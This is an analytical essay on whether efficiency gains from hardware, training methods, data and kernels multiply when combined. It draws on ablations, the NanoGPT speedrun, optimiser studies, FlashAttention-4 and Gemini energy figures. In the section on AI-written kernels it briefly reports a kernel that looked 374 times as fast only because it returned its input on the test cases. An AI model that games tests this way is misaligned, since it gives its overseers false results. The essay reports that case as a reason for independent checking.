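Anton and the TPU are well known because they worked, so their gains are weak evidence of what a new redesign would achieve. Suppose ten teams each rebuild a system, and one achieves 15x while the other nine abandon their designs with no gain. A historian who finds only the successful one will report 15x, although the geometric mean across all ten is only 1.3x.

David describes a redesign that sold well for a time and then disappeared. During the 1970s, manufacturers built computers solely for word processing, with their own software. Offices used them for contracts, insurance forms and other standardized documents. In the mid-1980s, personal computers rapidly displaced them. Buyers thought personal computers were more flexible and easier to upgrade, partly because many independent companies wrote software for them. The makers of word processors developed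 their software in-house and could not meet the demand for new applications. Digital Equipment Corporation, the leading maker of minicomputers, likewise stopped offering complete systems designed for newspapers and manufacturers and left the software to others.

These machines may still have been better at their own task. David argues that the general-purpose computer cut short the development of systems that could have made particular kinds of office work more productive, though he says there is no quantitative basis for judging whether users gained or lost overall. A customer choosing between the two in 1985 was also choosing which later programs they would be able to run.

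Fast chips for neural networks had also existed long before the TPU. Jouppi and colleagues describe SPERT-II, a 1995 speech-recognition workstation with a custom processor that ran neural networks 25 times as fast as a standard workstation. Users deployed twenty-five of these machines. Google considered custom chips in 2006 but decided against them because the few programs that could benefit would run almost free on spare capacity in its data centres. The TPU project began with reprogrammable chips, but the engineers gave them up because the chips could not compete with GPUs.

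Specialised designs have done better where the task stayed the same. David notes that the microprocessor began as a flexible part for portable calculators but lost that market to cheaper chips that could only do a calculator's job. The task in molecular dynamics has also been stable, since Anton 3 still applies Newton's laws to atoms, as the first Anton did. Even so, its designers added support for new kinds of force calculation and made the machine easier to program.

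## Do improvements in model training multiply when combined?

Measuring each of the gains in Anton or the TPU separately would have required building extra chips. Model researchers can run the equivalent test, called an ablation, far more cheaply. They train a small model, replace one component, train it again and compare the results. Experiments on training methods therefore provide some of the most direct evidence on whether gains multiply, although most of it comes from models much smaller than commercial ones.

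### Removing parts from a modern model

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a 3.6-million-weight transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one modern part at a time with an older one and measured how many times as much computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. This ratio is the part's compute-equivalent gain.

| Part | Modern choice | Older choice | Gain |
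|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (makes the network nonlinear) | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Positional encoding (marks the order of tokens) | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44x |
| Position of normalisation (rescales numbers inside the network) | Before each block | After each block | 1.87x |
| Type of normalisation | RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09x |
| Learning-rate schedule (how the size of each update changes during training) | Cosine | Inverse square root | Under 1.05x |
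| Optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) | AdamW | SGD | 1.67x |

They then built a "Retro" transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reverting the activation function, positional encoding, normalisation and schedule all at once. The separate gains from these four changes multiply to 3.55x, but the modern model was only 1.33x as efficient as the Retro one.

A second comparison started from an LSTM, the kind of network that most language researchers used before the transformer. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a total of 21.7x, but the researchers measured 7.9x. This adds little to the first result, because the predicted and measured totals both include the same step of about 6x from the LSTM to the Retro transformer. The rest of the prediction is the same 3.55x as before, so the shortfall is again a factor of about 2.7.

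The shortfall may be much smaller than that. The 1.33x comes from comparing curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to runs of at least 10¹⁶ operations. A transformer needs only about 10¹⁵ to reach the loss they used for the comparison, so they had to extend the curves below the data. In a footnote, they report that on individual training curves the modern model is 2.7x as efficient as the Retro one and 5.9x as efficient as the LSTM. The separate gains also came from a model of one size, so 2.7x is probably the fairer figure to compare with 3.55x, which makes the shortfall only a factor of 1.3.

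### Removing a part is not the reverse of adding it

Gundlach and colleagues call the combined gains "sub-multiplicative", but this doesn't necessarily mean that the gains overlap. They measured each gain by removing a part from a modern model, whereas the interaction defined earlier from S(A), S(B) and S(AB) uses gains from adding each change to the old system. With two parts, if the combined gain is less than the product of the gains measured by removal, it is more than the product of the gains measured by addition.

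Let E₀ be the efficiency of a model with neither part, E_A and E_B the efficiency with one of them, and E_AB the efficiency with both. The total gain is T = E_AB/E₀. Adding each part alone gives

a_A = E_A/E₀ and a_B = E_B/E₀

Removing A from the full model leaves B, and removing B leaves A, so the gains measured by removal are

r_A = E_AB/E_B and r_B = E_AB/E_A

Multiplying all four gives T², because E_A and E_B cancel. Therefore

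a_A × a_B = T² / (r_A × r_B)

If the removal gains multiply to more than T, the addition gains must multiply to less than T, which is complementarity.

Suppose improvement A alone makes a model 1.1x as efficient, B alone 1.2x, and both together 3x. Removing A takes the model from 3x to 1.2x, so A appears to give a 2.5x gain. Removing B takes it from 3x to 1.1x, so B appears to give a 2.7x gain. These two figures multiply to 6.8x, more than twice the true total, while the gains from adding each improvement alone multiply to only 1.3x.

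The researchers' explanation fits this reading. They compare an ablation to putting the engine of a Model T, Ford's early mass-market car, into a modern car. The engine might run far worse there than it did in the Model T because the other parts do not suit it. Parts that work much better with parts from the same era are complements, and an engineer who tested each one this way would credit it with too much of the progress since 1908.

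The argument is only suggestive with more than two parts. It holds if the parts interact only in pairs, but it can fail if three or more interact jointly. Suppose each of three parts gives 2x alone, any two together still give 2x, and all three give 6x. Removing any one part cuts the total from 6x to 2x, a factor of 3, so the removal gains multiply to 27x, far above 6x. But the addition gains multiply to 8x, which is also above 6x, so the parts overlap when added to the old model.

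Gundlach and colleagues reverted four choices. If those choices interacted only in pairs, the formula gives the product of the gains from adding each one separately to the Retro model. If the total gain is 1.33x, that product is 0.5x, so the changes would on balance have made the old model half as efficient. This is hard to believe, since researchers adopted the changes because they helped. If the total gain is 2.7x, the product is 2.1x, which is more plausible.

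Part of the shortfall could also come from tuning. The researchers retuned the learning rate after each replacement but kept most other settings at values that suited the modern model, which may have made older parts look worse than they were. Adding each part separately to the Retro model would show whether the changes are complements. Testing every combination of the four would take sixteen models.

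### Adding parts one at a time

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest hosted by *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), provides a long record of successive improvements. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and everyone trains on the same text. The first entry, from May 2024, took 45 minutes. By March 2026, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31x speedup. Wang (2026) reported in June that the company Recursive had reached 77 seconds.

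METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries contributed 6.7x, adapted ideas 3.0x and new ideas 1.6x. These multiply to roughly the total, but only because contestants timed each change on top of all the earlier ones, as Leiserson did with matrix multiplication. The record also leaves out every change that failed, including any that might have worked in a different order.

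The contest's best-known invention is Muon, an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW adjusts every weight separately. Muon first set a record in October 2024, cutting the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 1.26x speedup. Rupesh Srivastava later recombined the contest's techniques in *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* (2025) to compare the two optimisers on a modern, tuned model. AdamW took 10 minutes 15 seconds and Muon took 6 minutes 7 seconds, a 1.68x speedup.

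Muon's later speedup may be larger mainly because contestants had improved Muon itself, rather than because it works better with a modern architecture. One record refined Muon (24.9 to 22.3 minutes) and another spread its extra work across the chips (15.2 to 13.1 minutes). Multiplying these two gains by the original 1.26x gives 1.63x, almost all of the later figure. The comparison is rough, because Srivastava's two models also differ in some details of their output layers, but it is consistent with gains that simply multiply.

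Contestants may change the model, the kernels or both, and nearly all of the speedup came from the model. By January 2025 the time needed to reach the target had fallen 15-fold, and the text needed had fallen 13.7-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by Gundlach, estimates that everything except reducing the number of operations contributed only about 1.1x between 2024 and 2026. The contest began with well-tuned kernels, so there was little left to gain from improving them.

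The same analysis goes back further and divides a cost reduction among all three layers. Training the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, cost about $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it for $672 in 2024. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 10x, fewer operations for about 3x, and better use of the chips for the remaining factor of roughly 2.25. Like the factor for Dally's complex instructions, this last one was found by dividing the total by the other factors, so it cannot show that the gains multiply. Gundlach warns that the prices and the amount of training could each be wrong by a factor of four, which could leave no gain from better use of the chips. Karpathy had cut the cost to about $73 by January 2026, according to a post of his quoted in Willison (2026), for a total reduction of about 600x in seven years.

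Gains in the contest have become harder to find. The record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025 and then fell by 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents made about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest limited mainly to the optimiser and its settings. The better agent cut the human record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930, a gain of 2%.

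Some of the 31x would also disappear in a larger model. In October 2024, when the speedrun was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the first entry, Jordan used its method to train a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model matched GPT-2's performance on one benchmark for $233, while Karpathy's method at the time cost $576, about 2.5 times as much.

### Optimisers that lose their lead

The gains claimed for new optimisers can shrink even before they are multiplied by other gains. Inventors have often reported that their optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten new optimisers against AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. For each optimiser, they adjusted one setting at a time until no change improved the result. They then estimated how many tokens AdamW would have needed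 to reach the same final loss.

Many of the reported speedups came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe for a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimiser gained more than 1.4x. On the smallest models, multiplying a twofold gain from tuning by a claimed twofold gain from a new optimiser would give 4x, but the two together give at most about 2.8x.

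The lead also shrank as models grew. Muon's gain fell to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion weights, and its average score on ordinary benchmarks was no better than AdamW's. Extrapolating to 7 billion weights, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. More training data increased the gain. Muon was best on smaller amounts of data, but two rivals, Soap and Kron, overtook it on larger ones.

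A sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), partly reversed the decline by replacing weight decay with a method called Hyperball. Weight decay, which most developers use, shrinks the weights slightly at every step, while Hyperball holds the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball gained 20–30% over AdamW, compared with about 10% for Muon with weight decay, and the advantage grew with longer training. A model with 8 billion weights also finished with a lower loss than its AdamW counterpart, although the researchers chose the settings of both by hand. At least some of Muon's decline therefore came from its combination with weight decay.

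The sequel also contains a test of all four combinations, from the speedrun's optimiser contest. These are the numbers of steps each took to reach the target loss:

| | Weight decay | Hyperball |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 5,625 | 4,875 |
| Muon | 3,325 | 3,325 |

Hyperball alone gives a 1.15x speedup and Muon alone 1.69x, which would multiply to 1.95x. Together they give 1.69x, an interaction of −0.14, because adding Hyperball to Muon saved no steps, though it lowered the final loss very slightly. At 1.2 billion weights, however, adding Hyperball to Muon brought a clear gain, so two changes that overlap almost completely in a small model can still be worth combining in a larger one.

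Some small gains do not fade as models grow. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a modified form of weight decay for Muon. In small models, about 90% of its advantage disappeared after equally careful tuning of the ordinary form. The remaining advantage grew with model size, from about 10% to 21% of the original gap as the number of active weights rose eightfold.

### Changes that gain more in larger runs

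The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the main example of a gain that grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of model at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best results:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the computation used, A is a constant and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of training can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The first two are close, so the gain from modernising a transformer changes little with scale. The LSTM's exponent is lower, so it falls further behind as runs grow. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a loss of 4.4.

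These exponents imply that the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4x for every tenfold increase in its computation. Suppose a laboratory can afford a run in which a transformer is 10x as efficient as an LSTM, and new chips then provide ten times the computation for the same money. The chips alone give the LSTM a 10x gain, and switching to the transformer on the old chips also gives 10x. Together they are worth 240x in LSTM computation, rather than the 100x expected from multiplying the separate gains, an interaction of +0.89. The hardware and the model complement each other without either having to be designed to suit the other.

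A laboratory that already uses transformers gets only the 10x from the chips, so the measured rate of progress depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of that series improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it shows no progress relative to transformers without experts, where the advantage stays at 2x.

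Changing how developers divide computation between a bigger model and more text also gains more in larger runs. Under a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the computation would make the model about five times as large and use about twice as much text. Under the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, the developer would increase both roughly threefold. The efficiency lost by following the older rule grows with scale, although Gundlach and colleagues calculated this from a formula and could not establish which developers had followed that rule.

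They estimated a total gain of 3,360x since the LSTMs of 2012 by extrapolating to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations. That size follows the trend for notable models in 2023, not the steeper trend for the best models. The move to transformers contributed 352x, the Chinchilla rule 3.7x and everything else 2.6x. On a log scale, the first two account for 88% of the total. An earlier analysis of historical models, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, had estimated a total of 22,000x.

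The 3,360x estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates across roughly five orders of magnitude of computation from experiments on transformers with at most 29 million weights. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x. This range assumes that the curves still match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. Without that constraint, the range widens to between 17x and 2.16 million x, but the curves no longer match the experiments. Researchers also spent years learning how to scale transformers and made no comparable effort for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

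The finding that two changes account for most of the progress is more robust, since they did so in all of these tests. If it is right, most of the 3,360x gain did not come from stacking many small improvements, and past progress depended more on how much computation developers could buy than on whether small improvements multiply.

### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues left improvements in training data out of their total because these are hard to measure. A model's loss depends on the text used to test it, so losses on different datasets are not comparable. Beren (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, while noting that new architectures and optimisers were beginning to contribute more. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI also considers it possible that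 better data explains most progress in AI software.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports a direct test by Dwarkesh Patel (not the Dylan Patel of the hundredfold claim) and J. Han. They chose one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained a model on each of the 49 combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from a collection of web pages popular on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tasks, mostly multiple-choice. In their largest runs, of 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x and better model recipes gave 3.7x.

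The two gains multiply to 44x. But when the researchers compared the 2019 model and data directly with those of 2025, efficiency had improved by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. An error of one standard deviation in each estimate would not account for the difference, since raising the joint gain by that much gives about 20x, while lowering both separate gains still gives a product of about 26x.

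Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding one number for a model's recipe and one for its dataset explained 88% of the variation between scores. But a simple sum can explain most of the variation even when the interaction is large. The four corners of the grid have gains of 1x, 3.7x, 12x and 15x. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of efficiency, a simple sum explains 94% of the variation between these corners, even though the combined gain is only a third of the product of the two separate gains.

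As with the ablations, the meaning of the missing factor of three depends on how the separate gains were measured. If both are gains over the 2019 combination, the benefits of better data and better models overlap. If each is instead the loss from going back to the 2019 version while the other stays at 2025, the same numbers imply that better data and better models complement each other. Noise could also explain part of the shortfall, since Patel and Han trained most combinations only once and tuned little besides the learning rate. They expect the true uncertainty about the model gains to be larger than their error bars.

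In a follow-up, Gundlach questions how much of the data gain comes from better text. Karpathy's replication matched the smallest GPT-2 on one benchmark with about a tenth as much training, and the largest with between a quarter and a third as much. But OpenAI probably trained the originals on a small dataset many times over, while Karpathy used fresh text throughout. Gundlach suspects that better text would give only a 2x to 4x gain if the datasets were the same size. The rest would then have come from having more text and knowing how much to use, which could count as progress in either data or training methods.

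Patel and Han doubt that their ratio applies to the largest models. A small model has little capacity to spare, so it benefits from carefully selected text. A large model may learn more from a bigger dataset of lower average quality, because strict selection leaves so little text that the model must train on it dozens of times. They also think compute efficiency understates the value of work on models, because much of that work went into keeping larger runs stable enough to finish.

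## How much of a chip or kernel speedup reaches the finished AI service?

A better training method can shorten a whole training run, but a faster kernel shortens only the operation it performs. AlphaEvolve is a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions are developed further. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

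By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken only a small share of training time. If its share is p and it becomes 1.23 times as fast, the speedup saves p × (1 − 1/1.23), or 0.187p, of that time. A saving of 1% means that p is about 5%, or from 3% to 8% if Google rounded the figure. Even if the kernel took no time, training would be only about 1.06x faster. Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so Google presumably used other kernels for much of it. A forecaster who multiplied 1.23x by the gains from other layers would overestimate the total speedup by about a fifth.

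AlphaEvolve also improved the program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing. This figure is much smaller than 23%, but it already applies to the whole system. AlphaEvolve sped up a version of the attention kernel FlashAttention by up to 32.5%, but Google gave no end-to-end figure for that gain.

Some later results are much larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the software company Schrödinger made its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast, in both training and use, and that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Doubling the speed required changing operations that took at least half the running time. Klarna's engineers told Google Cloud that the system tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and found "deep architectural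 rewrites". It could change much more than one kernel, and Klarna's code may also have had more room for improvement than Gemini's.

### Kernels written by AI

In 2025, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* tested AI agents on about 220 tasks. Each agent received a working program and had to write a faster one with the same output. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the average speedup was 1.81x. The average rose to 2.01x when METR took the best result from any model on each task. If every attempt was slower than the original, METR counted the task as 1x, since a user would keep the old code.

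These speedups are relative to simple code in PyTorch, a common programming framework, but large AI companies use much faster code. METR estimated that leading laboratories spend about five engineer-years on inference for each model architecture. The tests also used a single GPU, so they left out communication between chips. The kernels were still useful to smaller projects, since optimising a program with o3-mini paid for itself after an average of 27 hours of running time on an H100.

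By October 2026, AI agents were writing some kernels that ran faster than expert code. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) told an agent to write a kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as an existing one without looking at its code, and gave it no special tools or advice on writing kernels. Running mainly on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the agent beat the best open-source library on 8 of 10 operations on Nvidia's B200 chip, with average speedups of 1.14x to 2.34x. It was slower on FlashAttention-4's forward pass, at 0.77x.

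METR's 2x and these newer gains should not be multiplied, because they are measured against different starting code. Someone who already uses a good library has most of METR's 2x.

One of the agent's runs shows why keeping only changes that bring an immediate benefit can lead to a dead end. The agent was writing a kernel for Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to standard attention, and the kernel to beat took 125 microseconds. Its first version took 302 microseconds. After about four hours it had reached 154 and judged that its approach was close to the limit of the B200's on-chip memory. It then switched to the chip's newest matrix instructions, and the time rose to 235 microseconds. After it reorganised the rest of the kernel to suit them, the time fell to about 96.

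The size of the gain also depended on how many cases one kernel had to handle. Chips process inputs of many sizes, and the best program for a short prompt may be poor for a long one. Chen, Peng and colleagues compared their agent with one that also had specialised tools, reference material and instructions. Both ran on Fable 5.1 and worked on four operations:

| What the agent received | Speedup when optimising for one input size | Speedup when covering all the test cases |
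|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | 1.18x | 0.71x |
| The goal and specialised help | 1.12x | 0.97x |

The baseline was FlashAttention-4 for one operation and kernels from a contest for AI agents for the other three. When the agents had to cover every case, neither agent kept its lead. A service that receives prompts of many lengths could install a separate kernel for each common length, but its engineers would have to generate and check many more kernels.

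Checking matters because an agent can write a fast program that gives wrong answers. Chen, Peng and colleagues cite an AI-written kernel that appeared to be 374 times as fast as the original because it just returned its input on the test cases. They tested the agents' kernels independently. On seven of the operations, 22 of the 26 sets of kernels written with Fable 5.1 passed.

The researchers timed only the kernels and gave no speedup for a complete model in their main results. If an operation takes 10% of a service's time, speeding it up by 2.34x, their largest average gain, makes the whole service only 1.06x faster.

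### FlashAttention-4 and the moving bottleneck

Attention involves two matrix multiplications with an exponential between them. The first multiplication scores how relevant each earlier token is. The exponential turns these scores into weights, and the second multiplication uses the weights to combine information from the tokens.

*FlashAttention-4* counts the clock cycles that each part needs. A core on Nvidia's Hopper chips performs 4,096 matrix operations per cycle, and a core on the B200 performs 8,192. Both compute only 16 exponentials per cycle. A typical block of attention compares 128 tokens with 128 others, using vectors of 128 numbers. It needs 4 × 128³ matrix operations and 128² exponentials:

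| | Hopper | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix arithmetic | 2,048 cycles | 1,024 cycles |
| Exponentials | 1,024 cycles | 1,024 cycles |
| Total if they run in turn | 3,072 cycles | 2,048 cycles |
| Total if they fully overlap | 2,048 cycles | 1,024 cycles |

Doubling the matrix rate makes this block 1.5x faster if the matrix work and the exponentials run one after the other, and 2x faster if they fully overlap, so the kernel determines how much of the chip's improvement a user gets. If Nvidia doubled the matrix rate again without speeding up the exponentials, a kernel with perfect overlap would get no faster.

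*FlashAttention-4* keeps the matrix units busy by working on two groups of 128 tokens at once. While the matrix units process one group, other parts of the core compute exponentials for the second. The two groups also take turns using the exponential units.

The kernel also computes some exponentials in software, on multiplication and addition units that would otherwise be underused. It splits 2ˣ into 2ⁿ × 2ᶠ, where n is a whole number and f is a fraction between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 2ⁿ only requires changing a few bits of the stored number, because computers already store such numbers with a power of two. For the other factor, the kernel uses an approximation:

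2ᶠ ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

The approximation is less precise than the hardware, but rounding the result to 16 bits hides almost all of the difference. The largest relative error after rounding is 0.390%, compared with 0.389% for the hardware. If the kernel computes a quarter of the exponentials this way, the exponential units need 768 cycles instead of 1,024.

FlashAttention-4 also rescales its results less often. The kernel subtracts the highest score found so far to keep the exponentials from becoming too large. Earlier versions rescaled all their previous results whenever a higher score appeared. FlashAttention-4 rescales only when the new score is much higher, and a correction at the end gives the same final result.

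Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. It has five matrix multiplications, and its bottleneck is the memory inside each core, which is no faster on the B200 than on Hopper. FlashAttention-4 moves some intermediate results to a type of memory that Nvidia added in Blackwell. It also makes pairs of thread blocks share data, so each loads only half of one matrix.

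On the B200, the finished kernel was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's library. Nvidia then added many of the same techniques to cuDNN, and the latest version runs at a similar speed to the kernel. A company could therefore gain up to 1.3x by switching from the older version, but almost nothing if it already used the latest one.

The chip's gain and the kernel's gain are also hard to separate. Blackwell chips don't support Hopper's matrix instructions, so engineers can't isolate the chip's gain by running a kernel that uses those instructions on a B200. The B300's faster exponential units compute the exponentials in this block in 512 cycles. That should make the software exponentials less useful, because the faster units relieve the same bottleneck.

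Programmers were still working on the B200's imbalance in October 2026. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) sets the number to subtract once, based on the first block of scores. It avoids most of the rescaling this way and recomputes any block that fails a numerical check.

### Combining quantisation with other methods

Quantisation and speculative decoding can multiply for one user and overlap almost completely for many. Suppose an H100 runs the 8-billion-weight model from the earlier example. Reading its 16-bit weights takes 4.8 milliseconds. Storing them in 4 bits cuts this to 1.2, though the chip still does the arithmetic in 16 bits. With speculative decoding, the model checks four tokens per user in each pass and keeps three on average. If drafting takes no time and memory reads fully overlap with arithmetic, the speedups are:

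| | One user | 59 users |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights alone | 4x | 4x |
| Speculative decoding alone | 3x | 3x |
| Product | 12x | 12x |
| Both together | 12x | 3.8x |
| Interaction | 0 | −1.16 |

With one user, the arithmetic takes so little time that checking four tokens adds almost no delay. With 59 users, the arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond for one token per user and 3.8 milliseconds for four. Those 3.8 milliseconds fit within the 4.8 needed to read 16-bit weights, but not within the 1.2 needed to read 4-bit weights. Adding speculative decoding to the 4-bit model therefore makes it slightly slower with 59 users.

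*Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization* found a similar conflict. On models with 4-bit weights, checking a draft with many branches took much longer than producing a single token, which offset part of the benefit of the smaller weights.

Quantisation and sparsity overlap for a different reason. Sparsity adds position markers, which quantisation does not shrink. When developers remove two of every four weights, they must also store the positions of the two that remain, which takes about 2 bits per remaining weight. This reduces four 16-bit weights from 64 bits to 36, a saving of 1.78x, but four 4-bit weights only from 16 bits to 12, a saving of 1.33x. Together, quantising from 16 bits to 4 and removing half the weights shrink the original weights by 5.3x, less than the 7.1x expected from multiplying their separate savings of 4x and 1.78x.

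The order in which a developer removes and rounds weights can affect a model's quality. Suppose four weights are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, and the developer wants to keep the two largest. Removing the others before rounding leaves 0.9 and 0.7. Rounding to the nearest half first turns both 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.5, so the program may remove the 0.7 weight instead of the 0.6. Two methods that each preserve quality when used alone may therefore reduce it when combined.

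### Networks with fewer operations that ran more slowly

Researchers met a similar problem with convolutional networks, which recognise images by applying filters across them. Early versions used large filters that suited GPUs well. Researchers then replaced these with sequences of operations that each took less computation. Lavin (2024) recounts in *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks* that the new networks needed fewer operations for the same accuracy, but engineers who deployed them often found that they ran more slowly, and many went back to older models.

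Lavin compared networks on an Nvidia A5000 GPU. These three have almost the same accuracy on a standard image test:

| Network | Multiply-adds per image | Share of peak speed | Time for 128 images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B4 | 4.5 billion | 7.4% | 203.7 ms | 82.9% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 7.4 billion | 30.6% | 80.6 ms | 82.7% |
| ConvFirst Tiny | 3.2 billion | 44.7% | 24.1 ms | 82.8% |

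EfficientNet needs 1.6 times fewer operations than ConvNeXt but uses the chip about four times less efficiently, so it takes 2.5 times as long. Its low-compute operations do little arithmetic for each byte they fetch. Ordinary software makes this worse by writing each step's result to memory and reading it back for the next.

The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the kernels. If both ran at the chip's peak rate, EfficientNet would take about 15 milliseconds and ConvNeXt about 25. A researcher who counted only operations would choose EfficientNet, even though ConvNeXt is faster with existing software.

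Lavin designed the ConvFirst network together with kernels that perform several steps at once and keep intermediate results on the chip. The network needs 2.3 times fewer operations than ConvNeXt and uses the chip 1.5 times as efficiently, which makes it 3.3x faster. He puts the gain at about 4x across the sizes he tested. Even perfect kernels would not make ConvNeXt Tiny faster than ConvFirst Tiny already is.

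Those two factors do not show how much the new network would gain with ordinary kernels, or how much fused kernels would help ConvNeXt. Lavin also did not write kernels for some parts of ConvFirst, which account for a small share of the work, so he estimated their time.

### Energy per Gemini prompt

A company can measure the whole service instead of guessing how much of a kernel's gain reaches users. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, did this for text prompts in Google's Gemini app. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the median prompt's energy use fell 33-fold, to 0.24 watt-hours. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to better use of the machines.

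AI chips used 0.14 of those 0.24 watt-hours. The processors and memory that support them used 0.06, and idle machines and data-centre overheads such as cooling each used about 0.02. If Google replaced its AI chips with ones that used half the energy to do the same work at the same speed, the total would fall to about 0.17, a gain of 1.4x. A kernel that let each machine serve twice as many prompts could save more, because the supporting equipment would also spend less time on each prompt. The gain could approach 2x, although busier chips usually draw more power.

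The 33x fall may partly reflect a change in which model answered the typical prompt. Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that serves the median prompt. Suppose a large model uses 1 watt-hour per prompt and a small one uses 0.1. If the large model's share of prompts falls from 60% to 40%, the reported figure falls tenfold, although neither model has improved. The average energy across all prompts falls by a factor of only 1.4, from 0.64 to 0.46 watt-hours.

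Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of prompts use a great deal of energy and distort the average. The median is a reasonable way to describe a typical prompt, but it can't show how much Google's total energy use per prompt fell. The figures also don't hold the quality or length of the answers constant.

The 23x and 1.4x gains multiply to 32x, which matches the reported 33x allowing for rounding, but they are probably not independent. Google used smaller models trained with help from large ones, and it notes that smaller models can handle bigger batches without making users wait longer. The new models therefore caused some of the improvement in machine use. The separate gains might have been quite different if Google had served the old models with the new scheduling methods, or the new models at the old batch sizes.

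There is also no separate factor for chips. Google says that its latest TPU, Ironwood, is 30 times as energy-efficient as its first publicly available one, but that comparison covers several generations, so it cannot be multiplied by a one-year gain. If newer chips served some of the prompts in 2025, their contribution is either small or already included in the other factors.

The carbon figures include a nearly independent gain. Over the same year, Google's emissions per unit of electricity fell 1.4-fold because it bought more clean power and moved some of its work. This saving applies to each watt-hour, however many a prompt uses. Multiplying it by the 33x fall in energy gives 46x, close to the 47x fall in emissions from electricity that Elsworth and colleagues report.

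## What have AI systems with jointly designed models and chips gained?

Reported gains vary widely among systems whose layers were designed to fit each other. Reshaping a model to suit a GPU gave about 1.2x, the Chinese company MiniMax claimed 55x for a system it rebuilt, and OpenAI reported 104x for its first chip in the most favourable comparison. These totals do not show whether the layers reinforced each other, because that would also require the gain from changing each layer alone. Google had the same problem with Gemini, since it could measure how much energy use fell but not how much each layer would have saved alone. Among the jointly designed systems, only a Google study done in simulation comes close to providing those separate gains.

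### Searching for a chip and its software together

*A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zhang, Huda and colleagues, 2022) describes FAST, a program that designs a chip and its software together. Goldie and Mirhoseini, who now argue for co-design at Ricursive, were on the team. FAST proposes a chip design, works out how to arrange a neural network's operations on it, estimates the speed in a simulator and tries again, up to 5,000 times. It doesn't change the networks, so it covers two of the three layers.

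The baseline was a simulated version of Google's TPU v3. When FAST could change only the software, the networks ran 1.7x as fast on average. When it could also design a new chip for each network, they ran 3.8x as fast, though this figure includes the gain from a newer manufacturing process. With the same process for both, the new chips gave 3.7x the performance per watt of rated power. Software doesn't change a chip's rated power, so the software-only gain per watt is also 1.7x, and the new hardware multiplies that by a further 2.2x. The 1.7x may be too high, because some of the new schedules might not run on a real TPU v3 without changes to the chip.

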